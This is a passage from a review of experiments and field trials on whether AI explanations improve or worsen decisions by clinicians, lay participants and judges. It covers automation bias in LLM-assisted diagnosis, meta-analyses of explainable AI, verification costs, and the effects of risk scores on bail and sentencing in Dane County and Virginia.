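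Earlier studies of visual explanations also had conflicting results. Kayser and colleagues cite one in which visual explanations improved diagnosis by doctors who were not specialists in the task, and another in which maps showing the location of lung nodules made no difference.

### What doctors look for in an explanation

Intrinsic trust requires both faithfulness and alignment with users. *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (Han, Ektefaie and colleagues, 2023) tested which of the two people respond to. The researchers asked 22 doctors and 22 computer science students to imagine advising an organisation on whether to recommend various image classifiers. They invented the classifiers and told participants that all were 97% accurate. For each classifier, participants saw an image with highlighted regions and a score for how faithfully this explanation described the model. The researchers had drawn the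 highlights by hand and made every score either very high or very low.

With chest X-rays, the doctors judged a model by whether the highlighted region was medically relevant, while the students relied more on the faithfulness score. The researchers then taught the students, but not the doctors, to tell male from female monarch butterflies. This time the students judged models by whether the highlights matched what they had learned. The difference therefore seems to come from knowing the subject rather than from being a doctor.

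| Explanation | People who know the subject | People who do not | What the explanation supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful, fits expert knowledge | Favour the model | Tend to favour it | Some trust |
| Faithful, conflicts with it | Oppose the model | Tend to favour it | Suspicion |
| Unfaithful, fits expert knowledge | Favour the model | Tend to oppose it | Nothing about the model |
| Unfaithful, conflicts with it | Oppose the model | Tend to oppose it | Nothing about the model |

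In the third row, doctors gave models credit for reasoning that, according to the score they saw, the models had probably not used. This is the dangerous result for medicine, because a developer could win doctors' trust with explanations that fit medical knowledge but have little to do with the model. The students would make a different mistake and approve a model that demonstrably relied on the wrong part of the image.

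The groups were small, and not all the results for people without subject knowledge were statistically significant. The task was also to decide whether to recommend a model, not how to treat a patient. In practice, a doctor is in a worse position than these participants, because heat maps do not normally come with a faithfulness score. She may only be able to check alignment, so someone else has to test faithfulness before she uses the software.

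### Right and wrong advice from language models

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 did not make significantly better diagnoses than doctors using conventional resources, although GPT-4 did well by itself. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes two later trials in which doctors did better with a language model than without one, but not clearly better than the model alone.

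Wrong AI advice considerably worsens doctors' diagnoses, even when they have learned about its risks. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six simulated patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

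Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given recommendations with planted errors scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points, with an interval from 8.3 to 19.7. Only half of the second group's recommendations contained errors, so the drop in scores on those cases was probably about twice as large. The trial did not compare recommendations with and without reasons, so it cannot show whether the reasons made the errors more persuasive.

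Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, did make this comparison. They randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. The last two columns show how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4 when its diagnosis and explanation were both correct, and when both were wrong:

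| Output | GPT-4's own accuracy | Gain over no AI | Agreed when both correct | Agreed when both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 90% | 31% |
| List of five possible diagnoses | 65% for the first on the list | 2.5 points | 88% | 80% |
| Diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 91% | 30% |

The radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning did best, scoring 7.2 points higher than those who saw only a diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped them identify GPT-4's errors. The table gives little support for this, because radiologists agreed with wrong diagnoses about as often when they saw the reasoning as when they saw only a diagnosis. The reasoning appears to have helped them identify errors only in comparison with the list.

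The reasoning group also had better advice, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step made it more accurate. In only the cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, the radiologists were 94.0% accurate with reasoning and 89.6% with a bare diagnosis, and the benefit of reasoning was no longer significant. This comparison leaves out many of the cases where AI help mattered most, and the radiologists still did better with reasoning when the researchers adjusted statistically for GPT-4's correctness across all cases. But the radiologists do not seem to have checked the reasoning closely. They agreed with correct diagnoses 94.0% of the time when the reasoning contained errors and 90.8% when it did not.

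In Xu, Hu and colleagues' (2025) *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, explanations looked less helpful and wrong advice less harmful. The researchers showed 153 primary care physicians photographs of skin diseases, with AI predictions that were right about 79% of the time. Some physicians saw only the prediction and the model's confidence. Others also saw a heat map, similar images or an explanation by a language model. Accuracy rose by 25.8 points with the bare prediction and by 17.7 points when the language model's explanation was added. The difference could easily be due to chance, since its interval ran from 20.7 points worse to 4.4 points better with the explanation.

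Wrong predictions hardly reduced the physicians' accuracy, whatever explanation they saw. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe quotes Xu's interpretation that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their training. But these physicians were right only 11.5% of the time on their own, so even accepting every wrong prediction could have lowered their accuracy by only about 12 points on average. The clinicians in the *JAMA* study started at 73.0%, so their accuracy could have fallen much further. Nagendran and colleagues also cite a study of 50 general practitioners in which only 10% correctly disagreed with wrong AI advice about a skin problem.

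Xu and colleagues found other signs that physicians can defer too much. Among physicians who saw language-model explanations, the share who were right only on images where the AI was right was 19 percentage points higher when the AI's answer came before their own. But the explanations also helped physicians judge how certain to be, which could help them decide when to ask a specialist. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with the explanations and 0.08 without AI.

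Two smaller studies found little benefit from seeing more of a model's reasoning. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, had 28 physicians diagnose five patients each, first alone, then with a language model's ten suggestions, and finally with its reasoning. The model helped physicians with less experience but not specialists. When the model missed the correct diagnosis, physicians often failed to improve or got worse, even after reading its reasoning.

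Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, presented explanations to 22 general practitioners as decision trees, flowcharts, tables or highlighted text. The format changed how much the doctors said they trusted the AI, but not their accuracy. They were already right more than 95% of the time, so there was little room for improvement.

### Citations and warning lights

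A language model can also support an answer with sources. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, built CORA, a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. They asked 46 dermatology physicians 16 questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer and citations, judged whether each source supported the answer, and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

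Their reliance depended heavily on whether the citations seemed to support CORA's answer:

| | At least one citation seemed supportive | None did |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted CORA's correct answer after a wrong first answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Kept a correct first answer when CORA was wrong | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The physicians had good reason to pay attention to the citations, since CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of the physicians who rated a question found a supportive source, compared with 65.8% otherwise. But when CORA was wrong and a source seemed to support it, physicians gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases.

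These figures do not prove that the citations caused the difference, because the researchers did not randomise how supportive the sources were. A physician who already found CORA's answer convincing may have read its sources more generously. The counts imply that CORA alone was right in about 87.5% of cases, so the physicians would have scored higher by always accepting its answer.

A more promising approach is to tell physicians how likely the advice is to be right. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians trained in AI recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 on six simulated patients, with serious errors planted in three. One randomly chosen group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each patient, a traffic light and a numerical rating based on the judgements of three other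 language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher, with an interval from 1.4 to 13.9.

These cues support extrinsic trust because they indicate reliability, not how ChatGPT reasoned. The trial cannot separate the effects of the general accuracy figure and the traffic light. Planted errors may also be easier for other language models to catch than the mistakes these models naturally share.

### From simulated cases to hospitals

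When researchers randomly choose who sees an explanation in a simulation, a clear difference between the groups is good evidence that the explanation caused it. The size of the effect in a hospital is much harder to estimate.

One reason is that researchers choose how often the AI is wrong. Half of the advice came from a biased model in the *JAMA* study, and half contained planted errors in the trials with AI-trained physicians. Suppose doctors are right in 80% of cases on their own, and explanations make them 10 points more likely to switch to the AI's answer when they disagree with it, whether or not it is right. If the AI's errors are unrelated to the doctors' errors, the effect on 1,000 cases is:

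| Share of AI advice that is wrong | Mistakes corrected | New mistakes | Overall effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 40 | 30 more mistakes |
| 5% | 19 | 4 | 15 fewer mistakes |

Whether a persuasive explanation helps or harms depends on whether the AI's advice is correct. An experiment in which the AI makes many errors can therefore show how doctors respond to bad advice, but not whether the system would help patients overall.

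Doctors who rarely see errors may also become less watchful. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish the system's credibility, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. On those 12, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. Real software that is right for months could build much more credibility than ten correct suggestions.

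Clinicians in hospitals also have protections against bad advice that they lack in experiments. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* points out that they can consult a patient's history and often have more than two possible actions. They can also examine the patient again, order another test or ask a colleague. The physicians in Xu and colleagues' study had only a photograph. However, people who know they are in an experiment may check advice more carefully than they would at the end of a long shift.

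Evidence from errors that a system makes by itself is more reassuring. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a randomised trial in which general cardiologists used the language model AMIE. The cardiologists reported clinically significant false statements in 6.5% of its responses, though they often described these as mild. They caught most of the false statements, and their assessments contained fewer errors with AMIE than without it. But because the 6.5% is self-reported, it may leave out mistakes that none of them noticed.

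Most of these experiments are also too short to test one of the best arguments for explanations, that users can learn from them where a model tends to fail. The clinicians in the *JAMA* study saw only three biased predictions. Kayser and colleagues gave participants 20 X-rays with each kind of explanation but told them that a different AI had analyzed each set. Han and colleagues presented every image as if a new model had analyzed it.

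Finally, few studies measure enough to show why an explanation helped or failed. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, a review, found only five studies that measured clinicians' performance, their attitudes to the AI and how often they followed it. Another review, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, found that trust matched the AI's competence in 11 of 57 studies. In one of those, explanations made clinicians better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting wrong ones, so an explanation could still help with a particular task despite the disappointing results elsewhere.

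## Experiments with lay people and judges

Few clinicians have time for experiments, so studies of them are often too small to detect modest effects. Researchers can recruit hundreds of lay people online, give them tasks with known answers, and pool the results of many experiments. The tasks are mostly everyday ones, such as pricing a used car, and mistakes have little or no consequence for participants. These experiments are a good way to learn how people in general respond to explanations, but a poor guide to what a particular doctor or judge would do.

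### The average effect of explanations

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined the results of 27 articles in which separate groups of people made yes-or-no decisions with different kinds of help. The effects are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores spread around the average:

| Explained AI compared with | Participants | Effect on accuracy | 95% interval |
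|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI without explanations | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

Only the second comparison isolates the effect of the explanations. Suppose people are right 60% of the time alone, 70% with AI advice and 71% with explained advice. Explained advice raises accuracy by 11 points over no help, but 10 of those points come from the advice alone. A company could quote the larger figure for its "explainable AI" even if nobody read the explanations.

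If people's accuracy varied as much as it did in the used-car experiment described below, where the standard deviation was 11.5 percentage points, AI with explanations would make them about six points more accurate than they are without help. The explanations would account for about one of those six points.

Even that point is uncertain. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, which was higher if, for example, the researchers dropped many participants from the analysis or did not describe how they assigned people to groups. The four studies with a high risk of bias found an average benefit from explanations of 0.28. The 17 with a low risk found 0.05, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.14, so the better studies are consistent with no benefit. Excluding only the high-risk studies reduces the overall estimate to 0.07, and its interval then includes zero. An earlier meta-analysis of only nine articles,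 by Schemmer and colleagues (2022), also found a small benefit that could have been due to chance.

The type of explanation made no clear difference. The average effect was 0.11 for feature weights and similar displays, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals. Haag concludes that the type of explanation does not systematically affect performance, but the intervals are too wide (−0.26 to 0.21 for counterfactuals) to show that all types work equally well. Haag suspects that an explanation helps when its form suits the task, so the same type could be useful for one decision and distracting for another. The studies did not report enough about their tasks to test this.

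They also reported too little for Haag to examine whether the AI's accuracy or the users' knowledge of AI mattered. Some groups without explanations saw how confident the AI was, which may have helped them and made explanations look less useful.

Even a real gain in accuracy may only mean that people agreed more often with an AI that is usually right. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse on average than the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better. To find out whether explanations improve judgement, researchers have to report separately how people respond to correct and incorrect advice.

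### Accepting more advice, right or wrong

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* reports an experiment with 240 people in Germany and Austria who had bought or evaluated used cars but did not sell them for a living. Each participant saw the photographs, specifications and prices of 16 cars and decided whether each price was reasonable. Three car experts had determined the correct answers. A language model, GPT-5.1, gave advice that was right for 75% of the cars, and half the participants also saw its reasons.

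Some participants saw only the model's overall verdict. Others also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs alone and the specifications alone. Explanations raised accuracy by 2.1 percentage points in the first case (from 61.8% to 63.9%) and by 3.8 points in the second (from 63.1% to 66.9%). The paper calls this a rise in "appropriate reliance", but the measure is simply how often people ended up with the right answer. Separating right advice from wrong shows where the gain came from:

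| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the advice when it was right | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| Overrode the advice when it was wrong | 40.0% | 37.7% |

People who saw explanations accepted more of the right advice but did not override more of the wrong advice. Because three-quarters of the advice was right, accepting more of it raised their accuracy by about 3.5 points, while the change in how often they overrode wrong advice lowered it by about 0.6 points.

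The small fall in overrides could easily be due to chance. Given the interval around it, the true override rate with explanations could be anywhere from about 32% to 44%, so explanations may have helped people catch a few more errors or made them miss considerably more. The overall gain in accuracy is also uncertain. It passed the researchers' planned one-sided test, but the usual two-sided interval just reaches zero.

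All four groups would have done better by always accepting the advice, which was right 75% of the time. Participants overrode it in 30.5% of decisions, and about two-thirds of those overrides replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

Showing the separate verdicts had a more worrying effect. People accepted right advice more often (74.7%, up from 69.8%) but overrode wrong advice less often (35.8%, down from 41.9%). The researchers had chosen the cars so that the overall advice was equally accurate whether or not the two verdicts agreed. Participants nevertheless treated agreement as a reason to trust the advice, and largely ignored disagreement. A doctor might similarly be reassured if a system reached the same diagnosis from a scan and from the patient's notes. That would be reasonable only if agreement made the diagnosis more likely to be right, which someone would have to test.

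The pattern was clearer among medical students. In *AI Transparency Paradox*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues gave 257 students 15 cases each, with advice from GPT-4 that was right 73.4% of the time. The students estimated the probability of each diagnosis before and after seeing the advice, and earned more for better estimates. Explanations raised their accuracy by 4.3 points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when it was wrong.

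With advice of that quality, the two effects together produce a gain of about 1.9 points. If the effects stayed the same for a weaker AI, explanations would stop helping when its advice was right less than about 52% of the time. Differences in the AI's accuracy may therefore account for some of the conflicting results in the field.

Students who had been unsure of the diagnosis responded most strongly to explained advice, whether it was right or wrong. These students also need help most. Khanna and colleagues propose showing explanations only when the AI is confident. This would work only if the AI is right more often when it is confident, which a hospital would have to check with test data.

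### A visible mistake that people missed

The explanations in these two experiments may have contained no sign that the advice was wrong. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues made sure that their explanations contained such a sign. They asked 218 people to rate how well six job applicants suited a position in insurance and finance. Participants saw each applicant's CV and a suitability score from an algorithm. Three scores were accurate, and three were 40% too low.

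Half the participants also saw a bar chart of how five factors, such as final grade and English skills, had affected the score. For the inaccurate scores, the researchers had distorted the bars as well. One applicant had above-average grades and spoke fluent English, but the chart showed both as counting against her. Anyone who compared the chart with the CV could see that something was wrong.

People who saw the charts stayed closer to the inaccurate scores than people who did not, although the researchers had expected the charts to help people notice the inaccuracy. The charts made little difference when the scores were accurate. People who saw the charts felt they understood the algorithm better, but were no more likely to find its scores surprising.

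The charts had a modest effect, accounting for about 3% of the variation in how far people moved away from the inaccurate scores. The researchers found this effect in an exploratory analysis they ran after their original prediction had failed, so it needs to be replicated. Participants did notice the errors to some extent. On a scale from 0 to 100, their ratings differed from the inaccurate scores by an average of 27 points and from the accurate ones by 15. The "true" suitability of each applicant was the opinion of six graduate students.

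*Unveiling the hidden layer*, by Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, also concludes that explanations can make decisions worse, but its evidence is weaker. The researchers asked 200 people to judge, with advice from an AI, whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000. They had altered some of the AI's input data so that it was right only half the time. About half the participants saw SHAP explanations. On average, participants abandoned a right answer for the AI's wrong one about once in the 12 tasks, and corrected a wrong answer 0.6 times.

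People who found the AI more transparent tended to trust it more and give it more responsibility for the result, and people who did so followed more of its wrong advice. But the researchers randomised only who saw explanations, not how transparent people found the AI. These links might therefore arise because trusting people rate any system as clear and competent and also follow its mistakes. The correlation between seeing explanations and adopting wrong advice was only 0.105, which could easily arise by chance among 200 people. The experiment suggests how explanations might cause harm but does not show that they did.

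People may also miss the clues in an explanation because they don't read it. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* reports an experiment in which 283 people predicted which university students would drop out, first alone and then with AI advice that was right 73% of the time. In one task, the explanation contained a hidden instruction to choose the wrong answer, which 87% of the participants who saw that task did not follow. In 44.8% of all cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation.

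This may have been a sensible way to save time, though it looks careless. The hidden instruction was in the easiest task, where the AI agreed with everyone's first answer. People generally took about half as long over their final answer when the AI agreed with them, and those who took longest were no more accurate than those who decided in a few seconds. But people who read explanations only when they disagree with the AI will not use them to find mistakes they share with it.

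### Explanations and the cost of checking

Two papers from 2023 proposed a reason why explanations often fail. Vasconcelos and colleagues, in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat overreliance as a choice in which people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit. Fok and Weld, in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation must let people verify the AI's answer if it is to help them make better decisions than they or the AI could alone. On this view, an explanation is useful when it makes an answer easier to check, whether or not it describes how the AI works.

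A simple version of the idea is that checking is worthwhile if:

chance that the AI is wrong × chance that checking reveals the mistake × cost of the mistake > cost of checking

Suppose an AI names the correct exit from a maze four times out of five, and choosing the wrong exit costs a player 60 cents. A check that always reveals a mistake is worth 0.2 × 1 × 60 = 12 cents. If the AI only names the exit, the player has to solve the maze to check the answer. If that takes 30 seconds and she values her time at one cent a second, checking costs 30 cents and she is better off accepting the answer. If the AI also draws its route, she can follow the line in five seconds and see whether it crosses a wall, so checking costs 5 cents and she should do it every time.

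A route that reaches the exit without crossing a wall proves that the answer is right, even if the route is unfaithful and the AI drew it after finding the exit in some other way.

Suppose software gives a defendant a recidivism score of 8 out of 10, with an explanation that his age and three earlier convictions raised it. A judge can catch a clerical mistake by confirming his age and making sure that the convictions are his. But she cannot check the prediction itself, because nothing in the courtroom shows whether he will reoffend. If she jails him because of the score, nobody will ever find out whether it was right. The explanation has almost no chance of revealing a wrong prediction, so reading it for that purpose is not worth even a little effort.

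If the hypothesis is right, explanations improve decisions most when people can easily verify the answer. In many such tasks, researchers could also have measured the AI's accuracy directly. Explanations would then be least useful when ground truth is missing, which is when people most want them as a substitute for testing.

Medical decisions fall between the maze and the recidivism score in how easily a person can check the software's answer. If software circles a suspected fracture, a radiologist can look inside the circle and judge for herself. But a list of contributing factors gives a doctor less to check when the software predicts that a patient will develop sepsis tomorrow. The hypothesis has less bearing on questions of law, because a judge can spot that a score uses a forbidden factor without knowing whether the defendant will reoffend.

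The closest recent test is the fact-checking experiment in *Show me the evidence*. It gave 208 people eight claims, such as that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. For each claim, they saw an AI's verdict and its certainty, and could open two pieces of evidence with a click. They then chose either to use the verdict or to do more research. Half the verdicts were wrong. One group also saw reasons for the verdict, another saw reasons for the AI's level of certainty, and a third saw neither:

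| | No explanation | Verdict explained | Certainty explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was right | 73% | 76% | 71% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 36% | 39% | 32% |
| Opened all the evidence for every claim | 83% | 57% | 55% |

Explanations had no significant effect on whether people used the AI's verdicts, right or wrong, but people who saw explanations opened less of the evidence. The explanations may have summarised the evidence well enough that people did not need to read it. Alternatively, people may have stopped checking because the explanations seemed plausible, which would have done harm if the explanations had been more misleading. The experiment cannot show which interpretation is correct. Some participants checked the explanations against the evidence and reported losing trust in the AI when the two conflicted.

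The experiment somewhat supports the idea that people check more when checking is easy. Nearly two-thirds of participants opened every piece of evidence. In an earlier experiment described in the paper, language models provided links to outside sources, and people opened at least one only 22–28% of the time. But the tasks differed in other ways, including the question participants had to answer. In pilot tests, the researchers asked people whether each claim was true, and people often read the evidence and ignored the AI. The researchers then changed the question to whether to use the AI's verdict, and set a time limit of five minutes per claim.

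The hiring experiment is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. Comparing five bars with a one-page CV takes very little effort, yet people who could do so stayed closer to the inaccurate scores. Perhaps they did not realise the comparison was worth making, or the chart convinced them before they made it. Physicians made a similar mistake in the study by Chanda and colleagues. They could check a language model's sources, but often gave up a correct answer when a source merely seemed to support a wrong one.

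None of these newer experiments varied only the effort needed to check the reasons given for the advice. A direct test would give everyone the same advice and reasons, but make the reasons easier for some people to check than for others. One group might see a quotation next to the passage it came from, while another would have to find the passage in a long document. If the hypothesis is right, the first group should reject more of the wrong advice without rejecting more of the right advice.

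### Risk scores in the laboratory

Laboratory studies of risk scores began before most of this work. Typically, lay people read a short description of a defendant, predict whether he will reoffend, and earn more for accurate predictions. Some also see an algorithm's prediction.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review two such studies from 2019. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found that participants who saw an algorithm's advice changed their own prediction in only 7% of cases. People have no reason to change a prediction that the algorithm shares, so this does not necessarily mean that they distrusted the advice. Green and Chen found that people who saw an algorithm's predictions were more accurate than people who did not, but clearly less accurate than the algorithm alone. The predictions led people to wrongly label fewer Black defendants and fewer white defendants as future offenders, but affected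 the two groups differently when the defendants were high-risk.

Green and Chen also compared ways of presenting the advice. According to *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, one group saw an explanation, and another had to make their own prediction before seeing the algorithm's. Making a prediction first improved the final decisions. A 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, described in the same paper, found that such techniques reduced overreliance more than explanations did, although participants liked them less. A court could ask the judge to record her own estimate before she opens the risk report, which requires no knowledge of the algorithm.

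These experiments probably make people look better at predicting crime than they would be in court, where judges seldom get prompt feedback. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that participants in a 2018 study by Dressel and Farid learned after each prediction whether it was right. They did considerably better than people in studies without such feedback.

The descriptions also contained only a few relevant facts, in the same format every time. A real judge hears from lawyers, reads police reports and victims' statements, and watches the defendant. Some of this information is useful, but some of it distracts from better evidence. An algorithm might therefore help a judge more than it helps a participant given only the relevant facts. On the other hand, participants only had to predict reoffending, whereas a sentencing judge must also consider how much punishment the crime deserves.

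This second task was the subject of *Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants* (2020), in which Skeem, Scurich and Monahan tested 340 real judges with experience of sentencing. Each judge read one description of a person convicted of a drug offence and chose between probation, jail and prison. The researchers varied only two things: whether the defendant was relatively poor or relatively affluent, and whether the judge saw a risk assessment. The poorer defendant was a casual construction worker who had dropped out of high school, and the more affluent one was a computer technician with a degree. Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice*, a summary of the study, gives the probability that a judge would choose jail or prison:

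| Defendant | Without risk assessment | With risk assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Relatively poor | 45.8% | 61.2% |
| Relatively affluent | 59.5% | 44.4% |

The same risk information made judges harsher towards the poorer defendant and more lenient towards the richer one. With equal numbers of poorer and richer defendants, the average chance of jail or prison would be about 53% with or without the assessment, so a court that monitored only how many people it locked up would see no change.

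The researchers suggest that the assessment changed how the judges viewed poverty. Without it, they may have seen poverty as partly excusing the crime, but once they were thinking about future crime, they may have seen it as a sign that the defendant would offend again. This explanation fits the results, but the researchers did not test what the judges were thinking.

The effect may also be smaller in practice. The researchers chose a case in which either probation or imprisonment was a reasonable sentence, so judges had unusual freedom. A drug case may bring stereotypes about poverty to mind more than other cases would. Judges in court have more information and meet the people involved. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because only about 85 judges saw each version of the case.

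Neither testing the instrument's accuracy nor faithfully explaining its score would reveal this problem, because both defendants had the same risk information and judges used it differently. An explanation might reduce the problem if it showed judges that the score already included employment and education, so that they did not count poverty twice. It might also make the problem worse by drawing attention to those factors. The experiment did not test explanations, so it cannot show which is more likely.

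## What happened when courts and hospitals used AI

Most of the experiments with clinicians, judges and lay people used cases in which nobody's health or liberty was at stake. Several courts and at least one national screening programme have now used AI advice on real cases in ways that let researchers measure its effects.

### The Dane County trial

From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, Dane County tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) much as researchers test a drug. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), a clerk numbered the cases in the order they arrived. The judge received a printout with the risk scores, the recommendation, and the defendant's age and criminal history only if the case number was even. Prosecutors did not know which number would come next, so they could not steer a case into either group.

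The judges also had information that the PSA does not use. They read a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and the defence lawyer sometimes told them about the defendant's job, family and time in the area.

Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 cases, about 40% of the trial. The table compares the judges' decisions with the tool's recommendations, which the researchers calculated for every case:

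| Tool recommended | Judge chose | Without printout (943 cases) | With printout (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |

Judges who had not seen the tool's recommendation decided differently from it in 30.1% of cases, compared with 24.5% for judges who had seen it. Seeing the recommendation therefore raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points (interval about 2 to 10). In both groups, about 70% of the differing decisions were more lenient than the recommendation.

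The printout hardly changed how many people had to pay bail, since about three-quarters of defendants received a signature bond with or without it. But it did affect who had to pay. When the tool recommended cash bail, judges imposed it 52% of the time with the printout and 43% without.

### Counting mistakes that nobody can see

More agreement with the tool does not mean better decisions. Some of the judges' mistakes are also hidden, because nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have stayed out of trouble if released. This is known as the selective labels problem. Randomising which cases come with the tool's printout partly solves it, because about the same share of defendants would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond in the group with the printout as in the group without it.

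The counts that Imai and colleagues published from a slightly earlier version of the data show how this works:

| Result | Without printout | With printout |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, then a new crime | 211 of 943 (22.4%) | 202 of 948 (21.3%) |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 494 of 943 (52.4%) | 503 of 948 (53.1%) |

The kind of mistake in the first row fell by 1.1 percentage points. The correct decisions in the second row rose by 0.7 points, so unnecessary cash bail must have fallen by the same amount. Together, that is about 1.7 fewer mistakes per 100 cases. But with so few cases, the margin of error is roughly seven points either way, so the printout could have helped somewhat or done harm.

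Ben-Michael and colleagues adjusted for differences between the defendants and found no significant change in either kind of mistake. The same was true when they looked separately at men, women, white defendants and non-white defendants.

The calculation leaves out judges' other aims and assumes the printout affected defendants only through the judge's decision. The lawyers on both sides also saw the printout, so a defence lawyer could have warned a client with a high score to be careful, though this probably made little difference.

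Judging the tool by itself is harder, because it never decided a case alone. Ben-Michael and colleagues could calculate only a range of possible results, but they found that following every recommendation would have led to substantially more unnecessary cash bail. They found the judges' own decisions preferable to the tool's if an unnecessary demand for cash bail is considered at least 1.78 times as bad as a signature bond followed by a new crime. Below that ratio, the data do not show which is better. The language model Llama 3, given the same facts as the PSA, was also harsher than the judges, but it is now an old model.

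### Different bail decisions, the same amount of crime

The final report covers the whole trial and follows defendants for two years. In *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) found that the printout made the most visible difference for some high-risk defendants. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for new criminal activity, 45% received a signature bond when the judge had the printout, compared with 58% when the judge did not. Most of this shift was to bail of $500 or less.

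The printout had no measurable effect on new crimes, which followed in 28% of cases with it and 27% without it. Violent crime, missed hearings, days in jail before trial and racial disparities did not change significantly either.

Griffin and colleagues tentatively suggest two explanations. The PSA may not have predicted risk well in Dane County, where people with high scores for missing court were only modestly more likely to miss it. The bail decision may also have had little effect on what defendants did. The researchers estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave under one bail decision but not under another. If that is right, even a perfect prediction could not have prevented much crime.

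The printout included the facts behind each score, but those facts could not make a weak prediction more accurate. If the scores predicted poorly for local defendants, judges lost little by overriding them, but they did not necessarily override the right ones. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no evidence that the printout made overrides more accurate.

### Virginia's sentencing scores

In July 2002, Virginia introduced a statewide risk score for sentencing. It covered people convicted of drug offences, theft or fraud whom the sentencing guidelines would normally send to jail or prison. The state wanted to divert the lowest-risk 25% to probation or a shorter sentence. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied what judges did with the score.

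The score was the sum of points for factors such as age, gender, employment and criminal history. If the total was below a cut-off, a ticked box on the cover sheet showed that the defendant was "Recommended for Alternative Punishment". Judges could find the exact score by turning the pages, but the papers didn't include the probability that someone with that score would reoffend.

Defendants just below and just above the cut-off are nearly alike, but only those below it get the tick, so comparing the two groups shows the tick's effect. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. So judges paid attention to the recommendation, but they diverted fewer than half of the people it covered. In an earlier report, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) found that the median judge diverted about 40% of them, the strictest judges about 20%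 and the most lenient almost 70%.

Stevenson and Doleac measured the overall effect by comparing how sentences changed after 2002 for people who were eligible for the score and people who were not. Sentences became shorter for low scorers and longer for high scorers, so total incarceration stayed about the same. They found no robust evidence that crime fell, as it should have if judges were now locking up more of the people likely to reoffend. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time.

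The published version, by Stevenson and Doleac (2024), likewise found no detectable gain in public safety or drop in incarceration. It also estimated that following every recommendation would have reduced incarceration but made sentences harsher for young people.

Age is one of the best predictors of reoffending, so young defendants received high scores. But courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency, because they consider young people less to blame for what they do. The 2019 paper estimates how the score changed the treatment of young defendants relative to older ones, and how much more it would have changed if judges had always followed it:

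| Change for young defendants relative to older ones | What happened | With full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of incarceration | +4 points | +15 points |
| Length of sentence | +12% | +53% |

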